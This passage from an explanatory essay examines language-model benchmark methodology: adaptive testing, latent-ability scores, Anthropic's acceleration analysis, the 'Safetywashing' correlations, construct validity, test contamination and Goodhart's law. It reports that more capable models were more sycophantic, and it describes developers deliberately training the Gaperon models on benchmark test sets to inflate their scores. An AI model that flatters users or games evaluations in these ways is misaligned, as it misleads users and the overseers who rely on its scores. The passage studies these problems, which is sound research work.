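They tried this on six models saved at many points during training. One measure was how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. A second was how much its score jumped about between neighbouring points in training. Lower is better for both:

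| Questions per benchmark | Rank error, random questions | Rank error, Fluid | Jumpiness, random questions | Jumpiness, Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

With 500 questions, Fluid Benchmarking lost most of its advantage in rank error, but its scores still fluctuated half as much. It also avoided mislabelled questions. A test of 100 random MMLU questions contained 0.75 of them on average, and the adaptive version contained 0.01. Strong models are often marked wrong on a mislabelled question and weak ones are marked right by luck, so the question has a low slope and the program rarely picks it.

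The method has to be updated as new models appear. If none of the original 102 models could answer certain questions, the method can't rank those questions by difficulty, and a much better model will quickly run out of informative questions. Hofmann and colleagues also tried fitting one ability across all six benchmarks, but separate abilities worked better. For precise comparisons, it is therefore worth scoring tests separately even when they correlate strongly.

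The largest study of this kind, *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covers only MMLU. It analysed the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 questions in 56 subjects. It estimated each model's ability in each subject and a general ability as close as possible to all 56. A penalty pulls the subject abilities towards the general one, which helps most in subjects with few questions.

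For most subjects, ranking models by their subject score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by general ability. The rank correlation with general ability was 0.99 for both subjects in the SMoRA table's Law column and between 0.99 and 1.00 for the three in its Medical column. Across thousands of models, those columns would add almost nothing to MMLU. They could still show effects of legal or medical training among eight versions of one Llama model, but much of the disagreement between the columns is probably noise. Quantitative subjects matched general ability less closely, with a correlation of only 0.44 for college mathematics.

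The new overall ranking had a correlation of 0.958 with the ranking by average score. The two shared 19 of their top 20 models, though many models lower down changed position. The method may be more useful for identifying 2,589 questions (19.6%) that carry no information about ability. Models got 17.1% of these right on average, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the reference answers are wrong or that the questions mislead models in the same way. Virology, the subject with the most errors in the manual check of MMLU, is also among the subjects with the most such questions.

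Better statistical methods can't detect whether a model was trained on the test questions. In the new ranking, 17 of the top 20 models belong to a single series, and users on Hugging Face's forum had already questioned its unusually high scores. About 98% of the models in the sample are community-made variants of a few originals, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

### Looking for faster progress

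A scale that covers several generations of models can show whether progress is speeding up. This matters to AI companies because AI could start to accelerate its own development. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses a version of the ECI to help assess whether the model meets it. If ability is not rising faster, AI can't be causing an acceleration, but a faster rise would still need to be explained.

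Anthropic combined Epoch AI's public data with its own results, covering about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It then drew one straight line through its earlier frontier models and another through its later ones, and divided the second slope by the first. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three models before Mythos Preview marked the break. When the break is at the last of those three, the second line has only two points.

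The company says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and got wide error bars for the new model. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, so few of its scores fell on the informative part of the curve.

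This kind of test often gives false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried a similar two-line method on simulated histories in which progress never accelerated, and the method reported an acceleration in 38% of them. On real data up to late 2025, it estimated that progress became 1.95 times as fast starting in April 2024, shortly before the first reasoning models.

Anthropic accepted that its own trend had bent upwards but concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of its research. It gave four reasons:

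- The staff responsible for the main advances said in interviews that AI had given them little help.
- The trend reflects work done with earlier models, so it says nothing about what Mythos Preview itself will contribute.
- Staff reported being about four times as productive with the model, but research also needs computing power, and the company estimated that overall progress would less than double.
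- Several early reports of major discoveries by the model turned out to describe smaller contributions.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but outsiders can't check them because the details are confidential. Anthropic also said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. The index was useful here because it prompted an investigation, but it could not establish the cause.

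The same approach works for a single field. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined only cybersecurity tests and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, compared with two to three months for GPT-5.5. Such an index is more relevant to a question about hacking than one that also includes maths and general knowledge.

### Safety tests that track capability

A latent score can also reveal whether a supposed safety test measures anything new. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether companies could present ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. They took the first principal component of 12 capability tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, as each model's capability score. It captured 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models. They then calculated its rank correlation with a range of safety tests, scored so that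 higher always means safer:

| Safety test | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | questions on long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | stereotypes | 0.29 |
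| BBQ, ambiguous questions | social bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The average correlation between capability tests was 0.68, so the first four safety tests follow capability at least as closely as a typical capability test does. A company could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model. However, the more capable models in this sample were more sycophantic, meaning they were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

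With only 26 models, the correlations in the middle of the table are imprecise, and the 95% interval for CrowS-Pairs runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.6. Ren and colleagues note that a low correlation doesn't make a test good, since a test that measured nothing would have one too. A property can also be important even if it correlates highly with capability. People need truthful models whether or not truthfulness improves with scale, but a better TruthfulQA score is little evidence of safety work beyond making the model more capable.

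The choice of metric can change the result even when the questions stay the same. Ren and colleagues measured how well models' confidence matched their accuracy on MMLU. Their results had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy when they used the Brier score, but 0.20 when they used a measure of calibration error alone. The Brier score combines calibration with how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones. It can therefore fairly compare two calibration methods on one model, but it mostly ranks different models by accuracy.

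## Whether a combined score measures general capability

People often take a high average on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval as a sign that a model is generally capable. How well the average supports that conclusion depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures what people say it measures. Psychologists developed the concept in the 1950s for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly.

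*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) argues that scoring a model is different from measuring it. People trust the height of the mercury in a thermometer as a measure of temperature because they know how heat makes mercury expand. Nobody has a comparable account of what makes an average of three test scores rise.

Truong and Koyejo describe two standards of validity. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. If "general capability" is only a name for a collection of separate skills, no test of it can meet this standard. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a looser standard, under which a score should correlate with the things the theory connects to the attribute and not with others. Most of the evidence on language models concerns this looser standard.

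The inference from a combined score to general capability rests on four premises:

1. Each test measures ability in its own field.
2. Academic knowledge, school arithmetic and short Python functions represent the range of things models can do.
3. Strength in one field can make up for weakness in another.
4. A model with a higher combined score will do better on new tasks.

### Leaked test items

A test can't measure ability in a field if the model has memorised the answers. All three tests are public, and developers train their models on much of the public internet. If a model has memorised a share $m$ of the items and would get a share $p$ of the rest right, then

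$$\text{score} = m + (1-m)p$$

Memorising a tenth of the test items raises a model's score from 30% to 37%, or from 80% to 82%. Leaked items therefore raise weak models' scores more and narrow the gaps between models.

HumanEval has so few problems that the average can shift if even a handful leak into a model's training data. If a model memorises five problems that it would otherwise fail, its HumanEval score rises by about three points and its average over the three tests by about one point. Raising the average by the same amount would take about 40 memorised problems on GSM8K or 420 memorised questions on MMLU.

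*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. It counted a question as leaked if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. By this rule, 13.8% had leaked. But many of MMLU's questions were taken from the web, and a search can't show whether a model trained on them. The paper also estimates that leaks add three to five points to scores, but it gets this figure by multiplying accuracy by the share of leaked questions and a fixed factor of 0.4.

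A second experiment tested whether the models themselves had memorised the test. The researchers hid one of the wrong options, told the model which answer was correct, and asked it to write the missing text. Five of the six models reproduced the exact wording for 13% to 21% of the questions. Some options are easy to guess, such as the next number in a series, but this is still fairly good evidence that the models had seen the test. The paper's headline figure of 72.5% is much less convincing because it includes questions for which a model only filled in a missing word or got half the words of an option right, which a good language model can often do from context.

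Reddy M and Karmakar also had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on plain paraphrases, and to 54.5% on versions that described people and things indirectly instead of naming them. Memorisation would explain such a drop, but so would harder questions, and working out what an indirect description refers to adds a step. GPT-4o itself did better on the paraphrases than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the originals, barely above guessing, so the scoring software probably failed to read many of its answers.

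For GSM8K, *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested four small models for signs of memorisation using CoDeC. CoDeC adds other items from the same test to the prompt and checks whether the model becomes less confident about an item's text. Extra examples usually help with unfamiliar text but can interfere with recall of memorised text. Confidence fell on 21% of the GSM8K samples for Gemma-2-2B and on 78% for Falcon3-3B. On iGSM, a set of synthetic maths problems, it fell on less than 10% of samples for every model.

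The paper also tested a version of GSM8K with the same problems but new meanings for the arithmetic operators. Confidence never fell on this version, and the paper concludes that the models must have memorised the original. But the added examples also show how the new operators work, which should raise confidence whether or not the model has seen GSM8K. The synthetic problems are a better comparison, though they may resemble one another more than GSM8K's problems do.

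Models, at least tiny ones, don't seem to learn much from memorising answers. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on text that contained up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test. Rewording the problems or changing the numbers eliminated the benefit.

Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand so that models wouldn't have seen them in training, but OpenAI then published them on GitHub, where model developers collect much of their training code. HumanEval+ adds tests but keeps the same problems, so a model that reproduces a correct solution from memory will still pass.

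Leaked test items matter less when all the models have seen the same data. All eight methods in the SMoRA table start from the same Llama model, so whatever Llama memorised probably helps them about equally. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that many flawed benchmarks together can still give a good estimate, because their errors average out. That works for errors that raise some scores and lower others, but leaks only raise scores, and three tests are not many. Each test probably gives a rough measure of ability in its field, but a difference of a few points between models from different developers could come from leaked items.

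### What the three tests leave out

Every item in the three tests is a short task in English that needs no tools and takes a single reply. A model can get a perfect average without searching the web, working on a project for several hours, reading an image, writing an essay or answering in another language. The tests also give no credit for answering "I don't know."

Models with nearly the same combined score can differ a lot on research-level problems. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, for instance, were one point apart on the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026 but 11 points apart on its research-level physics problems. The index includes such problems, but MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval do not, and they are too easy to separate two models at this level.

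Adding more tests doesn't guarantee better coverage, because a test may not contain what its name suggests. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 questions in ten languages. A language model labelled each question by its subject, the skill it needs and whether it concerns a particular culture. Of the English questions, 65.1% fell outside their benchmark's stated subjects.

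The labels also show why comparing scores across languages can mislead. More than half of the English MMLU covers the humanities and social sciences, while 76.1% of its Korean counterpart covers science, technology, engineering and maths. A model could do worse on the Korean test because it is weak at engineering, even if its Korean is excellent.

To see how much the mix of questions matters, the researchers drew sets of 1,000 questions using four methods. One picked questions at random, one balanced the subjects, and two copied the subject mix of other evaluations. A typical model's score varied by 3.4 points across the four methods in English and by 5.0 points in Korean.

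One defense of the three benchmarks is that a test doesn't have to resemble the work. Vocabulary scores give some indication of how well people read, although few jobs involve defining words. Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, so a few tests might stand in for many. This argument is strong for abilities that do rise together. It fails for admitting ignorance, because Artificial Analysis found no strong correlation between a model's hallucination rate and its general intelligence. For long tasks and tool use, the argument depends on how well scores on short questions predict performance.

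### Strengths that hide weaknesses

Here are two invented models with the same average:

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel | 85 | 85 | 40 | 70 |
| Willow | 65 | 60 | 85 | 70 |

A company that needs short Python functions should choose Willow, which solves more than twice as many of the programming problems, but the average does not show this.

Combining the scores would lose nothing if every item measured the same ability equally well. The Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, makes this assumption. It gives every item the same slope, so for a model of ability $\theta$ and an item of difficulty $d$, the odds of a right answer are $e^{\theta-d}$. Suppose a model gets exactly one of two items right. The odds that it was item 1 and not item 2 are

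$$\frac{P(\text{only item 1 right})}{P(\text{only item 2 right})} = \frac{e^{\theta-d_1}}{e^{\theta-d_2}} = e^{d_2-d_1}$$

The ability cancels out, so once the total is known, which item the model got right gives no further information about its ability. Truong and Koyejo prove the same for tests of any length, so the total contains all the information about ability. But this result doesn't apply to Hazel and Willow, because Hazel is far ahead of Willow on two tests and far behind on the third.

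An average can also be useful without measuring a single ability. A decathlon score combines ten events, and people can use it without believing in one underlying athletic talent. Similarly, if a user's work consists of equal numbers of knowledge questions, maths problems and programming tasks like those in the tests, the average is the share of that work a model will get right, which is 70% for both Hazel and Willow.

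A combined score is a worse guide if each job requires all three skills in turn. Suppose a model has to know a tax rule, do the calculation and write the code, and its score on each test is its chance of success at the matching step. Hazel then completes 29% of the jobs, Willow 33%, and a model that scores 70 on every test 34%.

Real models with similar overall scores also differ by category, though less than Hazel and Willow do. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compares 15 open models on 32,954 English questions. Among pairs within five points of each other overall, the median overall gap was 1.24 points. The researchers also calculated a "profile gap" for each pair by averaging the absolute gaps in each category. The median profile gap was 4.70 points across subjects and 5.02 across skills, and the largest was 8.46. Chance alone would make a profile gap positive, but it probably explains little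 of the 5.02 points, because so many questions were divided among only three skills.

For 29.5% of model pairs, the model that ranked higher on science ranked lower on art and sports. The researchers also built a test for a legal chatbot, with questions that required legal reasoning and free-form answers. Qwen3-Next-80B led on the general test, but a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, led on the legal one, and Qwen3-32B fell from third place to outside the top five.

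Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, look for the same problem inside single benchmarks. They studied 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, and invented a measure called HARMONY. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model does about equally well on all parts of a benchmark. The calculation has four steps:

1. A program groups the items by how similar the model's predicted answers to them are.
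2. It calculates the model's accuracy $a_i$ in each group and the overall accuracy $\mu$.
3. Each group gets a weight that grows with its share of the items, $w_i$, and shrinks as its accuracy moves away from the overall figure:

$$p_i \propto w_i \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right)$$

4. With the weights scaled to add up to 1, HARMONY is their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread, divided by its maximum for $k$ groups:

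$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

The bandwidth $b$ decides how far from the average counts as far. The researchers set it from the typical spread of the group accuracies, with a minimum of two points. This has an odd result, which three invented models with four equal groups illustrate:

| Accuracy in the four groups | Average | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
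| 63, 61, 59, 57 | 60 | 0.93 |
| 90, 70, 50, 30 | 60 | 0.93 |

The last two models get the same value, although one has nearly uniform accuracy and the other's accuracy ranges from excellent to almost useless. HARMONY measures the shape of the differences, not their size, so a reader still needs the separate accuracies.

When the researchers removed items that were too similar to others, scores on benchmarks with high HARMONY stayed roughly the same, while scores on those with low HARMONY often changed by a statistically significant amount. For example, scores stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but changed on the medical test PubMedQA. The researchers had removed more items from the low-HARMONY benchmarks, which alone could have caused the difference, but the pattern held when they removed equal shares from every benchmark.

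On GSM8K, with the problems divided into six groups, Qwen3-4B scored 79.1% with a HARMONY of 0.88, and Llama-3.2-3B scored 75.8% with a HARMONY of 0.70. An average can therefore be less representative for one model than for another, even on a narrow test of school maths.

The examples of hidden strengths are weaker. Qwen3-14B beat Qwen3-4B by 69.6% to 58.8% overall on MMLU's college physics questions but lost on special relativity and electromagnetism. Those two groups have only about 14 and 6 questions, and Qwen3-4B led by three questions in total. Splitting a score into many small parts reveals real differences along with a lot of noise.

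### Predicting performance on new tasks

An average with these faults could still be useful if it predicted how models do on work outside the tests. Kearns examined this using the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tests. Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used them to predict the scores on the missing task. Kearns fitted the predictions to the lowest 80% of scores and tested them on the highest 20%, to see whether they held for better models than those used to fit them.

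Kearns compared three methods. The first, Kearns's own, estimates five latent abilities and lets them depend on the model's size. The second uses five principal components of the scores, and the third uses only the number of parameters. These are the mean squared errors, on a scale similar to log-odds:

| Basis for the prediction | All 19 tasks | Without "Temporal sequences" |
|---|---|---|
| Five abilities that depend on size | 1.156 | 0.89 |
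| Five principal components | 1.473 | 0.99 |
| Size alone | 3.561 | 2.35 |

The last column leaves out one task that all three methods predicted very badly. With or without that task, known scores predicted the missing ones much better than size did. Kearns's method beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant ($p = 0.64$).

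These results only partly support the premise. Both of the better methods used five numbers per model, so they don't show that one average would do as well. But the first principal component always explained at least 73% of the variance in the known scores, which suggests that a single number would keep much of the information. The 19 tasks also come from one collection, BIG-Bench Hard, and share a similar format, so predicting a new one from the other 18 is much easier than predicting performance on an office project from MMLU.

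Kearns argues that the general ability found in earlier studies is mostly a stand-in for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the same scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and it rose with size. Adding size to the statistical model gave a better balance between fit and simplicity, although it fitted the scores slightly less closely. But size explained less than half of the variation in the main factor, and after Kearns removed its effect, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Larger models may also be more capable, in which case a good measure of capability should rise with size.

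A more practical test is whether a composite predicts what users prefer. On the website Chatbot Arena, people choose the better of two models' replies to a prompt, and the site turns these votes into ratings. *Chatbot Arena Estimate* (Spangher, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a composite that Google uses to estimate those ratings quickly. It combines tests of factual recall, social bias and problem solving, including several MMLU subjects. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.92, compared with 0.77 for MMLU alone.

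The composite's advantage over MMLU is less certain than it appears from these figures. The researchers tried several ways of combining the tests and kept the one that correlated best with the ratings, which favours their composite. The correlations also seem to rest on very few models. Judging by the published p-values, there were about nine for the composite, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.98, and about twelve for MMLU, giving 0.35 to 0.93. Both scores probably predict users' preferences to some extent, but there are too few models to tell which is better.

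The evidence makes it likely that a model with a much higher average will also do better on many new tasks. It gives little reason to trust a small lead, or to expect a high-scoring model to succeed at a particular job. Prediction also does not meet Borsboom's standard, because a score can predict success without measuring its cause. This would happen, for example, if scores rose together only because developers work on many skills at once.

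### Choosing models by their average

Developers often use an average to pick a training method, a data mixture or a version of a model. The winning score tends to be too high, even if nobody has cheated, because developers pick the highest score and chance errors affect every score. In the average of MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval pass@1, these errors typically produce a difference of about 1.1 points between two models like those in the SMoRA table. Among eight equally good candidates, the top scorer would then be about 1.1 points above the group's average by luck alone, and among a hundred, about two points above. Su and Geiping avoided this problem by reporting scores on questions they hadn't used to make the choice.

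Developers who make decisions by the average score will favour anything that raises it, including training data that resembles the test questions. The model may then improve at the tests and at little else, and a fresh set of questions from the same tests won't expose the problem. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

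*Gaperon* (2025) tests this unusually directly. It describes a family of open French and English models, some of which the developers deliberately trained on benchmark test sets. In the last stage of training, they shuffled the answer options and mixed the test questions with ordinary text. Their 8-billion-parameter model rose from 52.0% to 64.9% on MMLU, and their 24-billion-parameter model from 52.2% to 79.8%. The larger model's average over nine tests rose from 65.9 to 81.1, just below the 82.3 of Google's Gemma 3 27B. Judged by that average alone, the larger Gaperon model would seem about as capable as Gemma.

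The training had some wider benefits. On CareQA, a healthcare test that the developers had kept out of the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 39.4% to as much as 56.3%. The medical exam questions in MMLU may have contributed to this gain. Scores on three other unseen tests changed by less than four points.

Meanwhile, the model's writing got worse as the share of test questions in the training mixture increased. A language model graded its continuations of short stories, and the grades for coherence, style and originality each fell by roughly half a point, while grammar stayed about the same. With more than 75% test questions in the mixture, benchmark scores collapsed if the prompt differed even slightly from the format used in training. The average rose while an ability it didn't measure got worse, so a higher average no longer indicated a better model in general.

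For the SMoRA set, Zhao and colleagues chose training data to match the tests, which is a sensible way to compare how well eight methods learn several subjects at once. To find out whether SMoRA also makes models more capable in general, they would have to test the same fine-tuned models on subjects left out of the training data.
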